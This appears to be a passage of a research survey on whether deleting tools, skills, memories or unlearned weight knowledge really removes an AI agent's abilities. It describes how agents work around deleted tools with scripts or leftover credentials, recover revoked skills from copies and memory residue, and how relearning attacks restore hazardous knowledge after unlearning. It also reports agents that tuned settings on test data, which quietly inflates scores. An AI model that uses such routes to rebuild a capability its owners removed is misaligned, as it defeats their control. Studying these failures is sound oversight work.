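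The editor probably accounts for more of the weaker models' losses than Think and Plan do. When Dai and colleagues added Think and Plan to the terminal, GPT-4.1 scored 68.8% on Polyglot, lower than with the terminal alone. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse, and among the weaker models only GPT-4o improved.

Newer models depend even less on such tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 100 bug fixes and 93 computing tasks. The agents worked with their usual tools, without their file-editing tools, or with only one tool, which ran Python and shell code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points across these setups.

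The cost changed much more. With the single tool, Claude's computing tasks cost about 25% less than under the cheaper of the other two setups. But on the bug fixes, Claude wrote 40% more output because it had to write every edit as a script. Yang and colleagues explain that the shell has simple equivalents for the tools that read, search and write files, and that only precise editing is awkward there.

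*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of long coding projects, reports a similar result. It tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on chains of 20 requests about one code repository. None of three richer harnesses completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent, and GLM-5.3-Flash did up to 29 points worse with them. The harnesses differ in more than their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting any one tool. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks on research work, the best result also came from mini-SWE-agent, running Claude Opus 4.7.

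Scripts for a particular kind of work can help an agent more than general file tools do. *Harness^2* (2026), which presents a way to improve harnesses, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.4 on office tasks with an improved harness. Removing that harness's scripts lowered the score by 7.4 points, leaving it only 2 points above the score with the original harness. The test measured what the scripts contributed, but it did not include another round of improvement in which the agent could have replaced them.

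### Calls to tools that no longer exist

A model may fail after a tool is deleted because it keeps trying to call that tool. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a full set of tools with a shell alone on 500 SWE-bench tasks and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
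|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

With only the shell, the smallest model lost more than half of its successes. It often called tools that it had learned to use in training but that the harness no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. A harness that replied with a list of the remaining tools might have rescued some of those runs. The largest Nemotron model did better with the shell alone, at about half the cost on SWE-bench, because it combined several operations in one command.

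Mistral's results depended on the task. With all the tools available, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench. Limiting it to the shell lowered its SWE-bench score by 23 points. About a third of its shell-only runs there ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% of runs with all the tools. An agent's logs from before a deletion can therefore help predict what it will lose.

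The shell-only version also lacked an automatic check that reported errors after each edit to a Python file, which may explain some of the losses. Anyone testing an agent after deleting a tool should at least tell it which tools remain and let it run similar checks itself. Otherwise, the tester may conclude that the agent has lost an ability when it is only following an old habit.

### Business software without the ready-made tools

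Companies often connect agents to their software through ready-made tools for operations such as creating a record or updating a field. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools with a terminal from which the agent could write its own requests to the software's programming interface (API). On 729 tasks across three business platforms, four models completed 33% to 39% with the ready-made tools and 73% to 79% with the terminal.

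The ready-made tools did badly mainly because they didn't cover everything the tasks required. A single general tool for sending API requests closed most of the gap. The agent needed access to the API, and the terminal was one way to use it. If an owner deleted all 83 ready-made tools for ServiceNow, one of these platforms, but left the agent a terminal and a working login, the agent could probably still do nearly everything it did before.

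Ten of the 330 ServiceNow tasks involved impersonation, a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. The terminal agent failed all ten. It found what looked like the right API address and received a reply indicating success, but the change never took effect because it depended on cookies in a browser session. An agent with a browser needed only two clicks. Code that captured and replayed the cookies could have worked, but none of the agents discovered this.

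Another 40 tasks involved reporting values from dashboard charts. The terminal agent couldn't see the charts, but it could usually recalculate the values from the underlying tables. It couldn't reliably build an automated workflow in ServiceNow's visual editor, because the public API doesn't offer that function.

Agents with similar average scores can succeed at different tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal and browser agents completed 73.6% and 72.4% of the ServiceNow tasks, but the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed and failed 51 that the browser agent solved. Some of those differences are due to chance, but an owner who wants to know whether a deletion removed a particular ability should test that ability directly.

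### Losing the simulator

Engineers use Simulink to model a system, such as an electric car's drive, as a block diagram and simulate its behavior. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents written specifications for 101 such models. They then chose ten tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had done well in Claude Code, one from each of ten engineering fields, and repeated them with fewer tools.

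The agent normally used a set of tools for MATLAB, the program that runs Simulink. In one condition, it could still create, inspect, edit and compile models, but the server rejected every request to simulate them, including requests from the agent's own code. In the other, it had only ordinary file and shell tools, but it could still write a MATLAB script and run it from the shell.

| Average of three runs | All tools | No simulation | No MATLAB tools |
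|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered a model file | 100% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Model ran | 100% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Met basic engineering requirements | 100% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Overall score (out of 100) | 78.46 | 7.88 | 18.23 |

Blocking simulation cut off information that the agent couldn't get any other way, even though it sounds like a smaller change than removing the MATLAB tools. Without those tools, the agent could still run the simulator from a script. Each script started from scratch, so the agent had to reload its model every time, but it still scored 75.01 on the battery task and 85.81 on the fluid task, slightly above its scores with all the tools.

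Those two tasks account for nearly 90% of the total score without the MATLAB tools, and the agent scored zero on seven of the other eight. On the communication task, though, the agent scored higher without simulation (60.87) than without the MATLAB tools (zero). With only ten tasks, the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap widely (0 to 20 and 0 to 41). The experiment is therefore good evidence that each removal does serious harm, but weak evidence that losing simulation is worse.

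Useful work can also score zero. A model scores zero if it doesn't run or lacks a required part. Any other model's score is a weighted geometric mean of up to six ratings, so a zero on any one rating makes the whole score zero.

Missing information may not explain the entire drop, either. Without simulation, the agent delivered no model in nearly half of its runs, although it could still build and save one. It may have used up its effort on blocked requests, or withheld models because it hadn't tested them.

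Simulation is a calculation based on the model file, so in principle it belongs with the tools that package steps. But an agent can't rewrite Simulink in the middle of a task. It could write a simplified simulation in Python, which would test the agent's equations but not whether the Simulink model implements them correctly.

The losses look larger because Zhang and colleagues picked tasks with high scores and then reused those same runs as the comparison. Some of the high scores were probably lucky, so new runs with all the tools would likely average somewhat less than 78.46. But luck is very unlikely to explain a drop of 60 or 70 points, especially since the three original runs averaged 82, 76 and 77.

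The ten tasks also don't represent the whole benchmark. Over all 101 tasks, the agent averaged 42.86 with every tool available, so removing tools could not lower that average by 60 points. Tasks the agent can already do are still the right ones for studying deletion.

### Replacement code that breaks the rules

Agents can also write a replacement that runs but does the wrong thing. *TSFLab* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared workbench for research on forecasting, for example of hourly electricity use. The workbench has a guide with general instructions and 17 skills, a collection of cards that describe methods and datasets, and a tool called the runner that loads data, trains a forecasting model and scores it.

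Agents running GPT-6 Luna in Codex made three attempts to reproduce the results of each of four recent papers that had no official code. Reviewers accepted an attempt if it followed the required procedure, even if its results differed from the paper's.

| Setup | Accepted attempts |
|---|---|
| Full workbench | 12 of 12 |
| Without the cards | 8 of 12 |
| Without the runner | 5 of 12 |
| Without the guide | 3 of 12 |
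| No workbench | 8 of 12 |

Without the guide, agents wrote their own data loaders. All nine rejected attempts divided a dataset called ETTh1 at the wrong points. The standard procedure uses only its first 14,400 rows: 8,640 for training, the next 2,880 for choosing settings and the last 2,880 for testing. A loader that divides the data elsewhere still runs and produces a believable score, but the score isn't comparable to the paper's. ETTh1's card records the rule, so the agents could probably have looked it up, but they apparently needed the guide to prompt them to check.

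Without the runner, agents wrote their own code for training and scoring. Some chose settings by their results on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. Others averaged the errors of separate batches without weighting them by batch size. If a batch of 32 forecasts has an average error of 0.4 and a final batch of 8 has 0.8, this gives 0.6, but the average over all 40 forecasts is 0.48.

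Agents with no workbench did better than agents that had lost only the guide. This could be chance, since each setup had only 12 attempts, or the remaining parts may have misled agents that no longer had instructions for using them. Either way, the harm from removing one part doesn't show how well an agent would do if it built everything itself.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSage* that an agent performed substantially worse on 300 security tasks when they replaced its tools with a plain terminal. The full agent had professional programs for analyzing and debugging software and had written 39 tools of its own. The plain-terminal version lost both the supplied tools and the system for creating and managing new ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the tools and how much from losing the means to rebuild them.

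### What code can replace

A capable model can usually work around a deleted tool if it can still run code, reach the same inputs and check the result. This applies to file editors, search tools, format converters and ready-made API requests. Deleting them may make the task take more work or cause a weaker model to fail, but it is not a reliable way to remove an ability from a strong model.

Code can't replace a reading from a disconnected sensor, a record in a closed database or permission that the owner has withdrawn. The agent would need another source, and for published facts a search tool may provide one. An owner who wants to remove an ability should therefore also cut off access to whatever the tool connects to. For the expense-claims tool, that means canceling the login as well as deleting the program that uses it, since an agent that finds the password in a settings file can write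 a new program. Similarly, blocking simulation requires blocking every route to the simulator, including scripts.

Tools that enforce a procedure, such as TSFLab's runner, are harder to judge. The model can write the code, but it may not have learned the rule or may not check that it was followed. A replacement that runs without errors is therefore weak evidence that the ability survived, and a tester has to inspect how the agent got its result.

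Deleting the terminal itself has a broader effect, because the agent then can't run any replacement it writes. But the model can still write the program as text, and a user can run it.

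## Copies and memories that survive a deletion

In most experiments so far, the agent had truly lost the skill or tool, because each run began without a copy of it. But agents in everyday use leave copies behind. A skill's content may remain in other folders, in the text of a running session, in notes the agent wrote while using the skill, or in the weights of a model trained on the agent's work with it. An agent that can draw on one of these doesn't need to re-derive the skill.

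### Installed copies

AgentScope, a framework for building agents, extracts skill files from a user's library into the workspaces where agents work. According to its *Delete Skill* reference page, deleting a skill removes it from the library but not from workspaces that already have a copy.

Suppose a company deletes the expense-claims skill from its library after ten agents have installed it. New workspaces won't receive the skill, but all ten agents can still file claims as before. Testing the deletion on a new agent would miss this, because its workspace never had the file.

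A deleted skill can also come back if Claude Code downloaded it from the user's online account. According to Claude Code's *Extend Claude with skills*, if the user deletes the skill's folder by hand, the next sync downloads it again. Claude Code checks for changes about every ten minutes while someone is working. To remove the skill, the user has to turn it off in the account. If an organization turns off skills for everyone, Claude Code moves the downloaded files to a trash folder, where users can recover them until an automatic cleanup deletes them.

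Copies of public skills are harder to trace. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports more than two million listings on one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier. People mostly reuse skills by copying and editing SKILL.md files, and the registries don't record which file came from which.

Searching for identical files may not find the copies either. Sha and colleagues found one skill whose instructions were identical in 41 copies across 35 repositories. Each copy had a different header, so each file also had a different hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. A search by hash would have treated all 41 as unrelated. Comparing the instructions themselves does find them. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short text fragments in two documents, their similarity is

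$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for these copies. A reworded copy would score lower, so even this search could miss it.

### Sessions, summaries and memories

When a user deletes a personal or project skill, Claude Code removes it from the skill list within the current session. But if the agent has already loaded the instructions, they stay in the conversation. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code summarizes it and then re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total. A short skill can therefore remain available to the agent even after its file is deleted and the conversation is summarized.

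Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, gave agents information, such as a user's preference, and later tried to make them forget it while the session was still running. Deleting the stored memory did not change how often the agents revealed the information (86% to 100% of cases), because it remained in the session's summaries and plans.

Telling the agent to forget looked better when tested with a single question, but a set of six probes always drew the information out. After the original text was removed, the agents never repeated the forbidden words, but in 80% of episodes they still acted on the preference because they had paraphrased it in their own summaries. A search for a deleted skill's exact wording could similarly miss paraphrases that still influence the agent.

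Information also passes into long-term memory, which outlives the session. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), later replies and stored summaries still held what a user's message had revealed after the message was deleted. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often this happens. They planted 71 secrets, such as an apartment door code, in ten long conversations and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write summaries and lists of facts for later use. The model copied 60 of the 71 secrets exactly into at least one of these memories.

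The researchers then deleted the original messages and searched what remained. After an ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 of the 71 secrets in some form. When they encrypted each item separately and destroyed the keys to the original messages, they still recovered 67. Some of these recoveries were partial, such as a memory that mentioned a door code without giving the number, but they could read the exact secret in 60 cases.

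Some deleted content remained where an agent wouldn't normally look. Mem0, an open-source memory system, writes the old text of a deleted memory to its history file. In one small test, Ameur and colleagues asked it to delete every memory about three secrets. No active memory mentioned them afterwards, but all three were still on the disk. An agent would not find them by querying its memory, but it might if it had a terminal and permission to read those files.

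A skill is usually too long for a summary to preserve in full. But the summary may well keep an approval code or an unusual setting, which can then help the agent as a hint from a user would, without the user having to supply it.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined memory stores that contain procedures as well as facts. Agents turn records of past tool use into summaries, saved results, skills and sequences of tool calls. The researchers deleted some of the records and measured what share of the affected items, including everything derived from the deleted records, remained available to the agent. Across six memory systems, the share was 69.8% to 88.7% on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks.

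These systems were not designed to trace what an agent derives from a record, so their failure is not surprising, but it matters because an owner who deletes a record probably expects its derivatives to be deleted too. The *OBLIVION* (2026) benchmark found that agents could rebuild a revoked skill from leftover material.

### Backflow from the weights

Even a perfectly cleaned memory can fill up again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow. It can happen when the same information is in both the model's weights and the agent's memory:

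1. The owner deletes the information from memory.
2. A user asks a question that calls for it.
3. The agent finds nothing in memory, but the model answers from its weights.
4. The agent saves the exchange as a new memory.
5. On a later question, the agent retrieves that memory, as if nobody had deleted the original.

Backflow can also go from memory to the weights. If a developer removes information from the weights but leaves it in memory, the agent can retrieve it and use it in answers. Later training on those answers could put the information back into the weights.

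Wang and colleagues tested a remedy on an eight-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. They first blocked and deleted the chosen entries, along with summaries and other items derived only from them. They then trained the model to be as uncertain about the corresponding questions as an untrained network would be. They cleaned the memory first to keep deleted material out of this training.

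The table shows accuracy on 100 medical licensing exam questions that the agent was supposed to forget, and on similar questions it had not seen.

| Part cleaned | Questions to forget | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Cleaning only the memory lowered accuracy on the chosen questions by less than 4 points, and accuracy on the unseen questions fell almost as much. When the two were combined, retraining the weights caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Cleaning the memory lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points, but it also made it harder for an attacker to tell which questions the system had stored.

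These scores don't show how much the agent remembered. Before any cleaning, it did slightly better on unseen questions than on the ones it had stored, so it could evidently answer most exam questions from general medical knowledge. After the memory deletion, it may have used that knowledge to work out the answers again.

On a second set of medical questions, leftovers in the memory seem to have mattered more than what the model knew. Deleting the chosen entries left accuracy at 88.3%, but rebuilding the whole memory from the other entries, with the same weights, lowered it to 72.0%. Neither test counts how often an agent wrote a deleted item back into memory, so they are stronger evidence that weights and memory both need attention than they are for the full five-step loop.

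Some agents save procedures this way by design. Claude Code has a skill called /verify that builds and launches a user's program to check that a change works. If no one has recorded how to launch the program, the agent works it out and saves the steps in a skill file for later sessions. An owner who deletes that file may find a new one after the next check. The chart skill could return the same way, but the approval codes in the expense-claims skill could not, unless someone had trained the model on them.

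### Invented authors in three places

To separate memory from general knowledge, researchers need information that a model could not have learned elsewhere or worked out. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test called AUBench from an existing set of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers on topics such as family, awards and books. The researchers put these facts in a model's weights through training, in a Mem0 memory, and in 800 web pages that the agent could search offline. They then tried to make the models forget ten of the invented authors.

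Their definition of success covers all of these routes together. The recoverability of the target facts from an agent $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is a question about a forgotten author, $c$ is a route, such as the weights alone or the weights with memory, and $\alpha$ is a permitted way of prompting the agent and using its tools. The record of the agent's run is $\tau_{\mathcal{A}}$, and $S_f$ scores how much of the target information appears in it. The formula averages this score over the questions and takes the highest average that any permitted combination of route and strategy can reach. (The symbol sup means the least upper bound, which is just the maximum when there are finitely many combinations.)

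Unlearning succeeds if recoverability is below a chosen limit and the agent keeps enough of its other abilities. Blocking one route to recovery doesn't help if another works just as well. The earlier definition of what an agent can do without a skill is similar, since it used the highest unaided score across all conditions.

The definition can still understate what a persistent user could learn. Suppose the memory holds half of the facts and the web pages hold the other half. Each route then averages 0.5, so recoverability is 0.5 if the permitted strategies use only one route at a time, even though a user who tried both would get all the facts.

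Lin and colleagues applied gradient difference (GD), KL minimization (KL) and negative preference optimization (NPO) to each of two models. These unlearning methods train a model further to make it less likely to give the targeted answers. The scores below measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer, from 0 to 100. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8 on the ten authors and Qwen3-8B scored 43.6, using only their weights. The last column gives the highest of the four scores in each row.

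| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GD | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, GD | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, KL | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

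Adding memory raised the score in five of the six cases. The clearest example is Qwen3-8B with KL minimization, which looked like the most successful method for that model when the researchers tested only the weights. With memory and search, its score more than doubled to 36.9, the highest of the three methods. The researchers tried only a few strategies, so the last column is a lower bound on recoverability.

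Search, by contrast, lowered the agents' scores in every case. This isn't evidence that it helped them forget, because their average score on the other 190 authors also fell by half, from 34.9 to 17.3. Qwen3-8B often returned an empty answer, and in one example it described the wrong author. The agents were bad at using the search tool, and a better agent might have found the facts. In the case that reached 36.9, the agent searched on only 0.5% of the questions, so search results can't explain why it did better than with memory alone.

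Scores near 20 are also hard to interpret. One answer missed every important fact about an author but still scored 22.5, because it used many of the same words as the reference answer. A rise from 21 to 22 therefore means little, although a rise from 17 to 37 is harder to dismiss.

There is also some doubt about what the agents could look up. Lin and colleagues' description of the benchmark's construction implies that the memory and web pages covered all 200 authors, but according to a figure caption, neither contained the forgotten ones. One answer supports the description. An agent with memory correctly identified a forgotten author's mother as a zoologist, a detail missing from its answer based on the weights alone. If the caption is right, the higher scores must have another cause, such as memories of similar authors that helped the model guess or imitate the expected style.

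AUBench tests facts, such as the profession of an invented author's mother. Like the approval codes, these facts can only come from a copy, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent could re-derive a procedure.

### Finding copies and changing weights

To find every copy of a skill, its owner needs records of where the system installed it, which sessions loaded it and what the agents wrote afterwards. If those records are complete, the owner can include all of these in the deletion.

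A running session is the easiest case. If the skill's text entered at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, no earlier step can reflect it. Yao and colleagues restore the agent's state from just before step $\tau$, remove the text, and repeat the remaining $T - \tau + 1$ steps. If an agent loaded the skill at step 91 of 100, it has to repeat only ten steps. In their tests, this worked as well as restarting the whole session. This approach assumes that any actions the agent took after loading the text can be undone.

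Zhao and colleagues' system for stored memories records which items contributed to each new one. When an item is deleted, the system withdraws everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. If the records are complete, no affected items stay in use, but on ToolBench the system could restore only 22.4% of the items that were candidates for repair.

Ameur and colleagues use encryption so that nobody has to find the copies. The key to each memory depends on the keys to everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes every memory derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. With this system, they recovered none of the 71 secrets.

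The price is that many harmless memories become unreadable too. If a memory draws on $f$ messages and the owner deletes a random fraction $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

Deleting 1% of messages destroys about 4% of memories that draw on four messages each, but about 63% of those that draw on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1% destroyed 73.0% of memories when the model summarized whole sessions and could see earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The model could then write new memories from the surviving messages, which restored the agent's ability to answer questions about those messages.

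A system's records cover only what happens inside it, so they don't include copies that someone saved elsewhere before the deletion, or other sources that repeat the same information. A company can trace the expense-claims skill through its own workspaces and memories, but nobody has a list of every edited copy of a popular public skill.

Records can't solve the problem of knowledge in the weights either. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) took runs in which agents had used skills, removed the skills' text, and trained Qwen3-8B on what remained. A judge model then rated its work without skills 54.4% higher on average. Deleting the original skill files would leave that improvement in place.

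An owner could use a training log to find which models had learned from a skill, but those models would contain no skill file to delete. The owner would have to stop using them, restrict what they can do, or try to change their weights.

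## Relearning attacks on models trained to forget

Machine unlearning uses further training because the unwanted knowledge in a model's weights is entangled with knowledge the model should keep. A developer collects examples of the unwanted material (the forget set) and of the material to keep (the retain set), then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set.

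A model can do badly on a topic without having lost the knowledge, and relearning attacks test for this.

### How unlearning changes the weights

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. If it gives the correct word a probability of $p$, its loss on that word is $-\ln p$, and ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts them in the opposite direction on the forget set. Gradient difference also trains on the retain set in the usual way, so the quantity it minimizes is

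$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge.

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss, which has no upper limit. The loss is about 0.1 when the correct word has a probability of 90% and 4.6 when it has 1%, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) explain in *BLADE* that gradient ascent can therefore keep making large changes to the weights until the model is no longer useful for anything. Their method stops raising the loss on a word once the model is sufficiently uncertain about it.

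Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading text. The best-known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model so that forget-set text produces representations close to $c\,u$, where $c$ is a fixed size, while retain-set text keeps its original representations. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe this as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. When they applied a version of RMU to Zephyr-7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

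Neither approach directly requires the knowledge to be gone. Both change what the model does when it meets certain text, and a small change that blocks access to a fact may achieve that as well as erasing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has really removed the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, then

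$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Knowledge can fade from a model's behavior without meeting this definition. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a single weight, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The secret is either $+1$ or $-1$, and one training step on it with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. Each later step on harmless data, whose correct output is 0, multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after 50 such steps it is about $+0.0005$ or $-0.0005$. The output is then almost exactly what it would be if the model had never been trained on the secret, but its sign still reveals the secret.

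### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The held-out test checks whether facts a model was trained to forget are still in its weights. A tester splits the facts into two groups, retrains the model on one, and asks about the other. If the facts in the two groups are independent, any from the second group that return must have survived in the weights. Retraining on all the facts would prove little, since the model may be learning them again.

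Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used this design with TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They made a small model unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten authors, then retrained it on part of that material, leaving out every mention of one book per author. In one example, the unlearned model made up the title "Tensor Law", but after retraining it gave the omitted title, "Le Petit Sultan". In a second experiment, a model that had unlearned Harry Potter produced the name Hermione Granger again after retraining on passages about other characters.

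Retraining recovered the held-out names in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been more extensive. More retraining didn't always help. For the invented authors, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

Deeb and Roger ran a larger version with Llama 3 8B. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Their measure is

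$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. This rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model got 75% of four-choice questions right, a model that only guesses would get 25%, a recovery rate of 33%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 66%, which preserves about 82% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

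The result was different for facts that the researchers had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on randomly generated names and birth years. After unlearning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. In an earlier version of the experiment, the birthdays had seemed recoverable, but a reviewer's comment led the researchers to discover that some names appeared twice with different dates. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, reports the correction and says that unlearning seems to have removed these facts from the weights.

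Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

The birthday experiment also included a necessary control, a model that had never seen the birthdays and went through the same retraining. It reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, close to guessing, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the same kind of control for databases of linked facts. It compares each unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the facts and then given identical fine-tuning. The evidence of surviving knowledge is the difference $a_U - a_C$, where $a_U$ and $a_C$ are the held-out accuracies of the unlearned model and the control after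 fine-tuning. For a large language model, the control is often too expensive to build.

A low score on the held-out facts doesn't prove they are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the model, unblocking some might not unblock the rest. They tried to create a difficult case by training a model to withhold some birthdays but still give others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

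### What retraining restores and prompting misses

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes of unlearning by whether retraining can reverse the forgetting and whether the model also loses knowledge it should have kept. Ideally, the forgetting is permanent and limited to the target, but the paper reports only one case that looked like this.

After a single round of unlearning, the damage was usually limited and reversible. On Yi-6B, for example, a version of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One pass of retraining brought it back to about 77%. Since that pass used the whole forget set, the model may have relearned some of the material instead of regaining access to it.

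After many rounds of unlearning, performance often collapsed on everything. Adversarial prompts then no longer recovered the forgotten knowledge, and neither did putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt or storing the weights at lower precision. A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. In many cases, though, brief retraining restored both the knowledge and the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues explain that the other methods change the weights little or not at all, so they can't repair the damaged representations.

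Prompts work better on models that still function. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts recovered 53.6% of the target knowledge after a standard unlearning method and 38.4% after the new method it proposes. When retrained on at most 50 examples, the model took 290 steps to get back to 90% of its original performance after the standard method and 820 after the new one, which is still a small amount of training.

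Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that slow or absent recovery can be misleading. To compare unlearning methods, they used each one to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained each resulting model on the same 50 documents from the forget set.

| Effect of the unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
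|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed the model | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Changed the model without general collapse | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Damaged the model generally | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 0.000 to 0.012 |

The methods in the first and last rows seem to resist relearning best because those in the first row had removed nothing, so there was nothing to regain, and those in the last row, including plain gradient ascent (GA), had ruined the model. After GA, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was about a thousand times higher than before.

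Relearning raised accuracy by 0.274 after RMU and by 0.302 after its variant Adaptive-RMU, which is probably a full recovery in both cases. Ataee and Triantafillou report that gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 55.1%, to the level of chance. If chance is 0.25, the original accuracy was about 0.56. RMU lowered it by 48.4%, to about 0.29, so a gain of 0.274 brings it back to about 0.56. The same calculation for Adaptive-RMU gives almost the same result.

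The retraining documents came from the forget set, and the study had no control model that had never learned the material, so some of the gain may be new learning. But 50 documents are unlikely to contain the answers to a quarter of a broad set of questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

### Which training data brings knowledge back

Several studies have found that harmless data can undo unlearning, so a company might undo it by accident while fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the data's sentence structure often matters more than its topic. Researchers had previously assumed that the data had to be about the forgotten topic.

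Researchers made a model forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU, retrained it on one of two datasets, and tested whether it could give the forgotten authors' full names. One dataset contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, and it consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one setting, it restored names within a few training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none even after many.

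The names of other authors contain no information about the forgotten ones, so the model can't have learned the answers from them. A likely explanation is that unlearning had partly taught the model not to complete sentences of the form "The author's full name is ...", and training on such sentences reversed that. Yoon and colleagues support this explanation by showing that unlearning is harder to reverse if the developer first rewrites the forget set in many different sentence forms.

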